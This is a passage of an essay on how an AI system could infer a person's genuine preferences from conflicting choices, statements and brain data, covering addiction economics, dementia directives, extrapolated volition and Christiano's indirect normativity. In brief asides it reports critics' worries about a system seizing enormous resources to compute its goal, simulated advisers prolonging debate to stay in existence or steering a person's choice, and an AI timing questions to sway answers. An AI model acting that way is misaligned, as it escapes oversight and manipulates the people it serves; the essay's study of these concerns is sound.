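Addiction is a more promising case for using neuroscience to overrule choices, because addicts themselves often say that something has gone wrong. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) base an economic theory on the premises that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they know this and try to manage it.

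With ordinary goods, the dopamine system learns from experience to predict roughly how much pleasure will follow. An addictive drug acts directly on the prediction process, regardless of how much pleasure it gives, so the predicted pleasure grows out of proportion to the actual pleasure. Slower reasoning can still overrule the resulting impulse, but it does so less often as the prediction grows.

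In the model, a person is always in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode they choose what they prefer, which may include the drug. In the hot mode they take the drug regardless of what they prefer. Past use and cues make the hot mode more likely, and people in the cold mode plan with this in mind.

Many American smokers want to quit but keep smoking. In 2000, 70% said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Many relapse after the worst of withdrawal is over, which is hard to explain if people smoke to avoid withdrawal. More educated smokers are much more likely to succeed, although they are hardly more likely to want to quit or to try. Some addicts have themselves locked in clinics because they expect cravings, and some call their drug use a disaster while they are still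 using.

The theory implies that a tax on a drug can backfire, because someone in the hot mode buys it at any price and ends up poorer as well as addicted. Removing cues, for instance by restricting advertising, would do more good. Bernheim and Rangel do not treat every use as a mistake, though, because some people enter detox only to make the next high stronger.

Statements, choices and brain data would give conflicting evidence about what an addict who wants to quit prefers. Addicts may say they don't want the drug, yet they both buy it and check into clinics to avoid it. Brain data would show a strong response to drug cues, and might show that this response exceeds the pleasure that follows. Bernheim and Rangel take that excess to mean that the person has been misled.

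### The case for ignoring the brain

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject this use of neuroscience in *The case for mindless economics*. They argue that economic models don't describe how the brain works, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. In their view, a theory inspired by brain data adds something only if it predicts different choices, and economists can then test it on choices. They call declaring some choices mistaken "social activism", since it recommends that people change their preferences or that someone in authority intervene. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a talk on their joint work, describes the economist's notion of welfare as a definition, which evidence can't disprove.

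Their position is less helpless in the face of temptation than it sounds. In a 2001 theory, they looked at people's choices between *menus*, or sets of options available later. Leo might choose to have no cake in the house, which makes no sense if more options are always better. They explain it with two scores for each dish, *u* for how good it is apart from temptation and *v* for how tempting it is. A menu is then worth

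(highest *u* + *v* on the menu) − (highest *v* on the menu)

Suppose salad has a *u* of 5 and a *v* of 0, while cake has a *u* of 3 and a *v* of 4. If both are in the house, Leo eats the cake because its total is higher, 7 against 5. The table shows how well off he is in each case.

| What is in the house | What Leo eats | How well off he is |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 5 |
| Salad and cake | Cake | 7 − 4 = 3 |
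| Salad and cake, if he resists | Salad | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Leo is best off without cake in the house. We can tell because he asked his sister to hide it, so no brain scan is needed. But if the cake is already on the table, he is better off eating it, because the strain of resisting would outweigh the harm of giving in. An assistant that talked him out of it would then hurt him, but it would help him if eating the cake were a cue-triggered mistake of the kind Bernheim and Rangel describe. Researchers still disagree about whether sugar is addictive in this sense. Both theories recommend hiding the cake in advance, so a system could do that without deciding which is right.

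Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that explaining every mistake as a preference or a constraint strains the meaning of those words. American visitors to London look the wrong way and step in front of cars. Gul and Pesendorfer would say that a subjective constraint may make crossing only when the road is clear "unavailable" to them. Camerer objects that nothing stops the tourist from looking the other way. Psychologists study such errors with tasks that require people to suppress a habitual response. People do better at these tasks with practice and worse when tired or distracted. Merely calling the right strategy unavailable doesn't explain these effects.

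Gul and Pesendorfer had also complained that nobody had measured a feature of someone's preferences with a brain scan. Camerer answers with a study of how strongly people avoid bets with unknown odds. The strength of this avoidance varied with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, and the relationship implied that patients with damage there would score 0.85 on the researchers' measure. The patients' choices later gave a score of 0.82.

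That is an impressive prediction of what people will choose, but it doesn't show whether a choice was a mistake, and Gul and Pesendorfer have a point there. Someone who overestimates how much pleasure a choice will bring is wrong about what they value only if they were after pleasure, and assuming that they were is a normative judgement. Gul and Pesendorfer's own standard, which measures welfare by choices, also rests on a normative judgement. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a mostly critical blog post, observes that data on choices do not automatically measure welfare, and that preferring choices to happiness as the measure is a matter of opinion. The post concedes that neuroscience had so far contributed very little to economics.

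The assumption is easy to accept in the cases Rangel calls "easy" in *Neuroscience Meets Welfare Economics*, such as an addict who wants to quit but is often overwhelmed by cravings. Such a person knows which action is better before the lapse, after it and sometimes during it. The brain data explain how someone could act against that judgement, but the reason for calling the act a mistake comes mainly from what the person says.

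### Willing and unwilling addicts

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two people equally addicted to the same drug. One hates the addiction, and wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other is delighted to be addicted, and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. Neither can stop, but only the unwilling addict takes the drug against their own will.

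Frankfurt's explanation uses higher-order preferences. Both addicts want the drug, but they differ in which desire they want to act on. He thought this ability to take sides among one's own desires makes someone a person. He used the word *wanton* for a creature that follows its strongest desire without caring which one it is.

A willing addict and an unwilling one are hard to tell apart by their drug use, and their cravings might look identical on a brain scan. The quickest way to find out is to ask them, though the question needs care. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. A system that treated "I wish I craved it" as a request for the drug would do the doctor serious harm.

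Frankfurt's view suggests that the system should side with the desire Leo wants to act on. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order desire is still only a desire. If a craving has no special authority, it isn't obvious why a wish about the craving should have any. Leo might also disapprove of his disapproval, if he thinks his dieting is vanity, and then the system would need a reason to stop at one level and not the next.

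### Huckleberry Finn

Siding with the reflective self can also lead to terrible results. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is a white boy who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him escape is stealing from her. As they get closer to freedom, his conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, he can't do it and says "white". Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

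The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the case of Huckleberry Finn famous in a 1974 article. He reads it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, and notes that all the arguments support the bad morality. Huck concludes that he is no good at doing right and gives up trying, but he never decides that slavery is wrong.

If a system asked Huck what he wanted to want, he might well say he wanted the strength to do his duty, but he chooses to protect Jim. A scan would presumably show both sympathy and guilt, and the guilt would be tied to his considered beliefs, just as Leo's wish to lose weight is. A system that followed the rule for the unwilling addict would treat Huck's sympathy as a craving and help him send his friend back into slavery.

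Bennett argues that feelings and principles should act as a check on each other, so following feelings over principles is not a safe rule either. A parent who feels sorry for a crying child may need a principle to go through with an injection. But Bennett also discusses a case in which pity should have overruled principle, that of the SS leaders whom Heinrich Himmler praised for resisting what he called human weakness during mass murder.

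In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Bennett gives Huck too little credit. On her reading, Huck has more than a soft heart that happens to lead him well. Weeks of talking with Jim have taught him to see Jim as a person much like himself, and his feelings reflect this although his principles leave it out. He acts on it even though he couldn't state it as a reason.

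Huck's principles may still be his values, even if they are bad ones. The system would then have to decide whether to serve them, and better evidence about Huck wouldn't help. But his friendship with Jim is a value too, and it may be the deeper one. In an earlier article, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed judging people by how well an attitude fits with the rest of what they believe and care about, whether or not they approve of it. Huck's concern for Jim shows in much of what he does on the raft. An unwilling addict's craving may be just as strong, but it usually conflicts with nearly everything else in their life. A long record of behaviour or brain data could help a system detect this difference, but somebody would have to decide how much fit is enough.

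### A preference that depends on a switch

Sometimes the same person gives different answers about what they want in different states, and a machine controls which state they are in. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation through electrodes deep in his brain greatly improved his movement but made him manic, and mood-stabilising drugs did not help. With the stimulator off, he was clear-headed but bedridden.

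His doctors could not find a way to improve his movement without causing mania. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off, or in a psychiatric hospital with it on. They judged him competent to decide only when it was off, so they asked him then. He chose the psychiatric hospital, with the stimulator on.

His answer settled the matter because he was thinking clearly when he accepted a manic life. The case would have been much harder if he had refused stimulation whenever it was off and insisted on it whenever it was on. His words and choices would then have depended on the setting, and brain scans would probably have shown two different patterns of wanting, both accurate. The doctors' rule was to trust the state in which he could weigh the alternatives. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about which of his states counts. The doctors couldn't have reached it by asking him,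 because they would first have had to choose the setting in which to ask.

Whoever controls the stimulator also has a worrying amount of power, because they can influence the answer by adjusting the device before asking the question. A capable AI system might have gentler ways to influence answers, such as choosing when to ask Leo about cake.

### Earlier wishes in dementia

Dementia raises a similar problem, but nobody can restore the person's earlier state of mind. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She kept painting the same simple shapes and loved her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

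The philosopher Ronald Dworkin added a complication in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that Margo, while still healthy, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Now she has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and she is enjoying her life.

Her earlier words are clear and carefully considered. Her present words and choices suggest that she is content, and a scan would confirm that her pleasure is real. All of this evidence may be correct.

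Dworkin would honour the document. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo may have strongly wanted not to end her life in a state she found degrading, and she can no longer form a new view of that kind. Dworkin also argues that we respect people's decisions to let them shape their lives according to their own character, not only because they know best what is good for them. In his view, the first reason still applies after they have lost the ability to judge.

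Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, disagreed in a 1995 article, arguing that many people live day to day, without an overall plan that dementia could spoil. Those who sign such documents may know little about the disease and may imagine it as more miserable than it turns out to be. A competent patient who finds illness bearable can revoke an earlier instruction, but Margo can't. Dresser also took seriously the possibility that dementia changes a person so much that someone else, in effect, wrote the document. In her view, the woman alive now has interests of her own, which should carry more weight.

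In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between these, arguing that some people with dementia can still value things, meaning they think them good and don't merely enjoy them, even when they can no longer work out how to pursue them. Where the ability to value survives, their present values deserve respect as values. A system could look for signs of this ability, such as whether Margo takes pride in a painting or would be ashamed to have hurt someone. If the ability has gone, the system must still weigh a past conviction against a present pleasure.

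### Counting only uncontradicted choices

Most proposals for judging how well off people are when their choices conflict equate welfare with well-being, according to Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. In 2009 Bernheim and Rangel published a rule that needs no theory of well-being. It looks at choices under many conditions, such as the time of day or the way a shop displays its goods, and says:

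*x* is better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

Suppose Leo always takes fruit over a stale biscuit. He takes fruit over cake when he orders in the morning, but cake over fruit when he can smell the cake. Under the rule, fruit is better for him than the biscuit, but fruit and cake are not ranked. The rule also would not rank Maya's two bets, because she ranks them differently depending on whether she chooses between them or puts a price on each.

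The ranking cannot be circular. If cake ranked above fruit, fruit above yoghurt and yoghurt above cake, Leo could not choose any of them when offered all three, but he has to choose one. So there is always at least one option that nothing else ranks above, and there may be many.

The rule's caution is attractive in a system that might otherwise force its theory on people, but the rule becomes weaker as the evidence improves. A superintelligent system could predict what Leo would choose under hypnosis, in a rage or after a drug that made him love stale biscuits. If those choices count, almost every preference will be contradicted by at least one of them.

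Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow some choices to be thrown out, and they allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience to be used in deciding which. Nobody would take the American tourist's step into London traffic as evidence of a wish to be run over, because the tourist misunderstood the options. The same reasoning might justify discarding choices made when a drug had distorted the brain's forecast. It is less helpful for Leo, who knows exactly what a slice of cake is and what it will do to his diet. It doesn't help with Margo, since we would still have to decide which stage of her life to count.

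### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda aims to turn a person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions and definitions. In outline:

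1. The system finds the person's *partial preferences*. These appear when someone mentally compares two situations that differ in only a few ways, such as an evening with cake and the same evening without it.
2. It puts these preferences on a common scale and weights them, for example by how strongly the person holds them.
3. It uses higher-order preferences to adjust the weights.
4. It combines the results into one utility function, filling in situations that the person has never considered.

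A simple version adds everything up. Say Leo's craving counts 6 points in favour of cake and his concern for his health counts 4 against it. The total is +2, so the system serves cake. But he also wishes he didn't have the craving. If that wish halves the craving's weight, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and he gets salad. If it removes only a quarter, the total is 4.5 − 4 = +0.5, and he gets cake.

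The same figures could describe Huck, with 6 points for protecting Jim, 4 for obeying his principles, and a wish that he were less soft-hearted. If the system halves the points for whatever a person disapproves of in themselves, it will favour keeping Leo on his diet, but also Huck betraying Jim. Giving higher-order preferences less weight for Huck than for Leo could avoid this, but whoever set the weights would already have to know which preference should take priority.

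Armstrong wants the method to find an answer that is good enough to avoid disaster, and he doesn't claim that this answer is uniquely correct. He expects people's many partial preferences to protect them. For instance, a system that considered ending all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain would find that most people have plenty of preferences against total loneliness. This is reassuring only if the system has found those preferences and given them enough weight. If a separate program works out the utility function and then hands it over, even a very intelligent system acting on it can't make up for something the program left out.

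### Bargaining among the parts of a person

When a decision depends on a weighted total, a small concern can have no effect on it, and bargaining is one way to prevent this. Economists already describe companies as groups of people with different goals who make deals, and Camerer suggests treating an individual in the same way. Lewis (2011), writing on the neuroscience of addiction, describes addiction as a repeated series of choices that allow negotiation, and sometimes cooperation, between immediate and long-range goals. An addict's resolution to drink only at weekends looks much like a deal between these goals.

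The standard mathematical solution comes from John Nash, who showed in 1950 that a few plausible conditions on a fair deal lead to one formula. The parties should choose the agreement that maximises

(gain to one side) × (gain to the other side)

where each gain is measured from what that side would get with no deal. If either side gains nothing, the product is zero, so neither can be ignored.

Suppose Leo's craving gets 1 point for each night with cake in a 30-night month, and his health gets 1 point for each night without. If both would get 0 points without an agreement, the best agreement maximises the product of their points, *n* × (30 − *n*), where *n* is the number of nights with cake. The product is highest at 15 nights with cake and 15 without.

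Now suppose that without a deal Leo would give in to the craving on 20 nights, and binge so heavily that his health would gain nothing from the other 10. The formula becomes (*n* − 20) × (30 − *n*), and the answer rises to 25 nights. Leo would get more cake because his craving is harder to control, which seems a poor reason.

The answer also depends on how many parties the system counts. If it treated Leo's craving as two, one for sugar and one for comfort, each scoring a point for every night with cake, it would maximise *n* × *n* × (30 − *n*) in the version where no party gets anything without a deal. Leo would then have cake on 20 nights instead of 15. Bernheim and Rangel describe the brain's forecasting and reasoning as two ways of predicting what one person will enjoy, not as separate selves, so on their view there are no separate parties to bargain.

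### Whether there is a consistent person inside

In a 2016 article, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the project of "purifying" preferences. They say that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's job is to work out what the agent would choose without that distortion. Infante and colleagues found no psychological evidence for such an agent.

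Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake if it is at the front of the display and fruit if the fruit is. Even with unlimited attention, memory, self-control and reasoning power, he might still feel more like having cake when he sees it first. His preference depends on the display, and this involves no error of logic or fact that better reasoning could correct.

This objection is a serious problem for the idea of a hidden utility function, and for any attempt to find out what Leo "really" prefers by subtracting his biases. It is less of a problem for the 2009 rule, which can leave cake and fruit unranked, or for Armstrong's agenda, which explicitly involves constructing an answer. The objection is also weaker for people like the smokers who try to quit year after year, because they have a settled view of what would be better and can state it themselves.

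Sugden's alternative is to give people more opportunities to get what they want at the time, without asking which of their preferences are genuine. This works well in the cafeteria, and perhaps for Maya while she is torn between teaching and law. It is harder to apply to Leo when he asks his sister to hide the cake, because in the afternoon he wants to have fewer opportunities that evening.

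## What a person would want if they knew more

Leo's afternoon and evening desires about cake conflict. Many philosophers would settle the conflict by asking what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well, a method called *idealisation*. The method is meant to correct for ignorance, as with Fred, who would ask for the other box if he knew where the diamond was. Idealisation might also resolve conflicts, if a better-informed Leo could say which of his desires should win. Muehlhauser and Helm end their survey of human motivation by recommending theories of this kind as a promising basis for machine ethics.

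### Full-information accounts

Henry Sidgwick discussed the idea in 1874, and Richard Brandt turned it into a test for individual desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts, without any praise, blame or pressure. Suppose Leo went hungry as a child and still hoards food. His urge to hoard fails the test if it would fade after he repeatedly pictured being able to afford groceries. An unhealthy desire can still pass, such as a love of cake that would survive everything he could learn about sugar.

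A fully informed version of a person can have different needs from the real person. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. The fully informed version already knows the time, so they wouldn't want to look it up.

Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of them, making no errors of reasoning, would want their actual self to want in their real situation. Railton imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A better-informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

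Lonnie and Fred each have a clear goal and are wrong only about how to reach it, so telling them the missing fact is enough to help them. Leo already knows what cake does to his diet. Picturing the facts more vividly might strengthen his resolve, but it might also strengthen his craving, because one of the facts is how good the cake tastes. In 1988 David Velleman objected to Brandt that people can picture the same facts in many ways, with different effects on what they want. A film of a heart operation might put Leo off cake when a table of health risks would not, and we can't tell from the phrase "fully and vividly informed" which one to show him.

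### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky built a more elaborate version for AI. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they changed in certain ways, which his definition lists in a series of clauses:

- **Knew more.** The person gets the facts they lack, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- **Thought faster.** They get more time and reasoning power. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
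- **Were more the people we wished we were.** They make the changes to themselves that they would make if they could. A smoker might lose the craving they want to be rid of.
- **Had grown up farther together.** They keep living among other people as they develop, because someone who made all their decisions alone in a padded cell could turn out very differently.
- **Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.** Only the desires and traits that the person would want to count are included.

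The rest of the definition mostly concerns humanity as a whole. The system would act where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree, which is what "coherent" means in the essay's title. It might prevent a disaster that nearly everyone would want to avoid, but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky remarks that there is no little display on the back of your neck that shows your volition. The "complete readout of your brain-state" is only the raw material, which the system combines with what it knows about the world. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, he describes the simplest case. Say someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water:

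1. The system builds a model of how the person makes decisions. The model correctly predicts that they will drink from the glass.
2. It separates the model's values from its beliefs.
3. It replaces the beliefs with its own, more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now asks for water.

The scan can't complete step 2 without the assumptions about beliefs and preferences that Armstrong described. Extrapolation can also make a labelling error worse. In the restaurant example, a system that confused how likely Maya thinks she is to get a table with how much she enjoys the meal would "correct" her taste in food and leave any false belief about the tables alone.

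### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolation won't always give a clear answer, so Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust it. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the result is | You have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far your wishes contradict one another | You would not want a banana if you got one, but would complain if you didn't |
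| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to you now | Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, which is a short distance |

At a medium distance, a person would need a long period of education and argument before the result seemed obvious in hindsight, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

Maya's choice between teaching and law probably has a lot of spread, because small events could tip it either way. Leo's wishes about cake are muddled if he would regret eating it and resent going without. Yudkowsky says an early AI system that finds too much spread or muddle should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

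He also thinks a system should need more certainty to do something on a person's behalf than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay he moves these rules out of the core design because they could make the system's starting rules too hard to revise.

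### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky's most detailed example is about a murder. Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people and must be stopped. His words and his choice agree, so an observer who relied on either would conclude that he wants Steve dead for the sake of others. The readout and the extrapolation from it reveal more:

- Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him. The rest is rationalisation.
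- Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody.
- His wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth.
- If his hatred faded, he would reject the decision to kill Steve and be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, but suspects that if people could routinely modify their own minds, we would treat Fred's later regret like his regret at choosing the wrong box. (He would refuse to help with a murder in any case. The example asks only whether doing so would count as helping Fred.)

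Exposing Fred's hatred matters because he has a higher-order preference against acting on hatred. If he were happy to kill out of hatred, he could accept the finding and carry on. *Normative extrapolated volition* gives a milder example, in which someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and change their mind.

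Always siding with a person's reflective judgement would condemn Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim out of sympathy and wishes he were strong enough to turn him in. Extrapolation improves on this by also testing whether a person's standards would survive further learning. Fred's opposition to hatred outlasts the myth that inspired it. Huck's belief that he is stealing from Miss Watson would probably not survive a wider education, while his concern for Jim would. But the answer depends on what kind of education the system imagines. If all of Huck's teachers were slaveholders, he might become more certain that he should betray Jim.

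### Asking a model of the person

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed leaving the extrapolation to the person. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a way to find its goal instead of the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea roughly like this, where *w* is a possible world:

*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after ideal reflection

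Christiano tried to make "ideal reflection" exact enough to write down as a mathematical definition. In outline:

1. Researchers collect data about one person's brain. The definition picks out the simplest model that fits the data.
2. The definition places this modelled person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and plenty of time. They can make it pleasant, and create models of other people to work with.
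3. When the modelled person has finished deliberating, they produce a way of scoring what happens in the real world.
4. The AI system tries to make that score as high as possible.

The system doesn't have to run the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the proposal, compares it to defining a number as "how many primes there are below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰". Nobody can count them, but the definition is exact, and the answer is clearly more than a million. Similarly, a system could be confident that the modelled person would condemn torture without knowing everything else they would conclude. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano adds that the system might improve its predictions by watching people or asking them questions.

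The proposal combines reading a brain with asking a person. It uses brain data to model the person, then takes the values from the modelled person's answer. This avoids the problem of labelling which circuits are beliefs and which are preferences, because the model only has to think and answer as the person would. Instead, it needs the normative assumption that people value whatever they would endorse after this kind of deliberation.

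One critic in the discussion doubted that a system could always make such predictions. Suppose the researchers replaced the brain data with a short code from which an unlimited computer could recover the data. The definition would pick out the same person, but a system unable to break the code could not tell from the definition that this person would condemn torture. The argument for safety therefore assumes that the system can recognise what the definition is about. Another worry was that the system might seize enormous resources to calculate the answer before learning that people would object. A reader replied that a system able to see why seizing the world would be useful could probably also see that it should avoid destroying it.

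Other readers doubted that the modelled person would remain a good judge. They argued that if someone kidnapped you and shut you in a box for life to answer a moral question, you might become ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that the modelled person could create comfortable surroundings and company. He accepted that their values could change in other ways. For instance, someone who realised they were hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people. Another risk is that a person with unlimited computing power might find so many pleasures that they never finished the job.

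The designers would also have to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what environment and for how long. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each choice could strongly affect the result. Christiano does not consider the proposal an adequate solution. He says only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

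### Judging lives one has not lived

Suppose Maya could ask a fully informed version of herself whether to teach or practise law. This adviser would have to know what both lives are like. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. For example, part of an Amish woman's life may be not knowing what the outside world offers, so an adviser who remembers living in a city can't experience that life as she does.

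Sobel considers an adviser who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad, and anyone tough enough to withstand it might be too unlike the original person to speak for them.

Connie Rosati developed a related objection in 1995. An adviser who could absorb so many lives would need abilities and traits that Maya lacks, and Maya could reasonably ask why such a different person's wishes should have any authority over her. If thirty simulated years in court had taught the adviser to love conflict, her enthusiasm for law would be a poor guide for someone who hates arguments.

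Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that an AI system can tolerate some mistakes by the adviser if it uses the advice as evidence of Maya's good. The standard is higher for a philosophical theory that defines her good as whatever the adviser wants for her, because the theory has to give a plausible answer in every case.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from Bostrom. The system would simulate many versions of Maya, starting from different ages and following different paths, and let some of them vote and trade votes. This would avoid the need for amnesia and help with another of Sobel's objections, that a person's informed views change over time and leave several advisers who disagree. But no member of the parliament could compare every life, and if most of the paths led to insanity, choosing members at random could produce what they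 call "a vote by the mad".

Readers of their article found further problems. Simulated advisers might put their own interests first, for instance by prolonging the debate to stay in existence, or by recommending whatever would make Maya most like them. The parliament also needs a rule for what happens if its members can't agree. Bostrom's original version, which was not about a single person, gave each member an equal chance of becoming dictator. Applied to 100 versions of Maya, this could go badly wrong. Suppose 99 of them would each produce a result worth 1 to the others, but one has become cruel and would produce a result worth −100. For the 99, failing to agree is worth on average

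(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

They would be better off agreeing to a result worth nothing, so the cruel version could demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted this objection, which Thomas Cederborg had raised about a parliament of all humanity. A different rule could prevent the problem, but as with Leo's nights of cake, somebody would have to decide what each side gets if they don't reach a deal.

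Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might look at Maya's life as we would look at our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament may not solve this. Yudkowsky offers an answer in a comment on their article. Losses typically hurt people about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please them. Judging outcomes as gains or losses leads to inconsistent preferences, so any extrapolation would have to correct for it anyway. With that correction and an accurate model of Maya, the adviser would judge her life by what it is like for her, without treating it as a terrible loss.

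Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but that is no reason to give him heroin now. He would rather a system work out how his present values judge the experience. His argument is convincing for heroin but less so for teaching, because a year in a classroom might show Maya something valuable that she can't yet appreciate. The system would need to know which experiences teach people about their values and which corrupt them, and people's present values may not be enough to determine that.

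### The order of information

What an informed person wants may also depend on the order in which they learned things. Suppose Maya gives meaning a weight of 0.5 relative to money, and prefers teaching if the weight is above 0.5 and law if it is below. A month with teachers moves the weight halfway to 1, and a month with lawyers moves it halfway to 0.

| Order | After one month | After two months | What Maya prefers |
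|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, then lawyers | 0.75 | 0.375 | Law |
| Lawyers, then teachers | 0.25 | 0.625 | Teaching |

Both versions of Maya have had the same two experiences, but in a different order, and they want different careers. Someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. Philosophers have no similarly accepted rule for how experience should change a person's values.

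Yudkowsky's measure of spread partly answers this objection. A system could simulate both orders of learning, detect that the answers differ, and leave the decision to Maya. That would be sensible, but she would be as torn as she was at the start. For a smoker who has tried for years to quit, almost any order would probably lead to the same answer, so extrapolation would support the wish to quit.

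The result also depends on which mind the extrapolation starts from. Yudkowsky worries that an infant, extrapolated only from its present mind, might become a strange "super-infant" instead of an adult, because it has no wish to grow into one. He also worries that people with Alzheimer's disease might lack the complexity to want rescuing. For Margo, the woman with dementia who had refused treatment in advance, the system would have to choose between extrapolating from her healthy mind and from her present one. Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about much the same choice.

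### Which changes count as improvements

*Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument, also discusses a 2005 challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to trust someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch about the time, because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on what that person thinks. But if something is good for Maya only because an ideal version of her would want it, there is no independent answer for that version to get right, so it is unclear why an informed Maya should have more authority than a hypnotised one.

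One reply is that Maya's own standards explain the difference, since she wants to learn facts and doesn't want to be hypnotised. Yudkowsky's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" is meant to capture such standards, and Ku's MetaEthical.AI program relies on a similar idea. This reply works well when a person's standards for which changes to accept are consistent.

Maya's aunt keeps a shrine for her late husband's spirit, and might refuse to let anyone extrapolate her wishes without her belief in that spirit. If there are no spirits, working out what she would want if she "knew more" would remove the belief, but following her wishes about the extrapolation would keep it. Yudkowsky has the system ask which desires a person wants included before it works out their volition, which seems to favour her present view. But if she knew more, she might be glad that someone had corrected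 her.

### Simulations that might be people

A detailed enough simulation of Maya might be conscious. If it were, a system that simulated a thousand of her possible lives would create a thousand people, some of them miserable, and deleting them afterwards might be killing them. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention this concern briefly, and one of their readers quotes a passage about it from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. In the novel, most civilisations either avoid simulating people in such detail or commit to keeping the simulations running. Some think switching the simulated people off is harmless if it is done instantly and without warning.

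Maya's consent wouldn't solve the problem, because she can't consent on behalf of the people in the simulations. Memory loss wouldn't solve it either, since an adviser who forgets a miserable life has still lived it.

The best reply is that a system can often predict what someone would conclude without recreating their thoughts in full. A friend can tell that Fred would want box B without simulating his neurons. Yudkowsky says that the system's model of possible lives "had better be abstract" for this reason, and Christiano's proposal requires only reasoning about what the modelled person would decide. In Banks's novel, too, clever approximations are enough for most questions.

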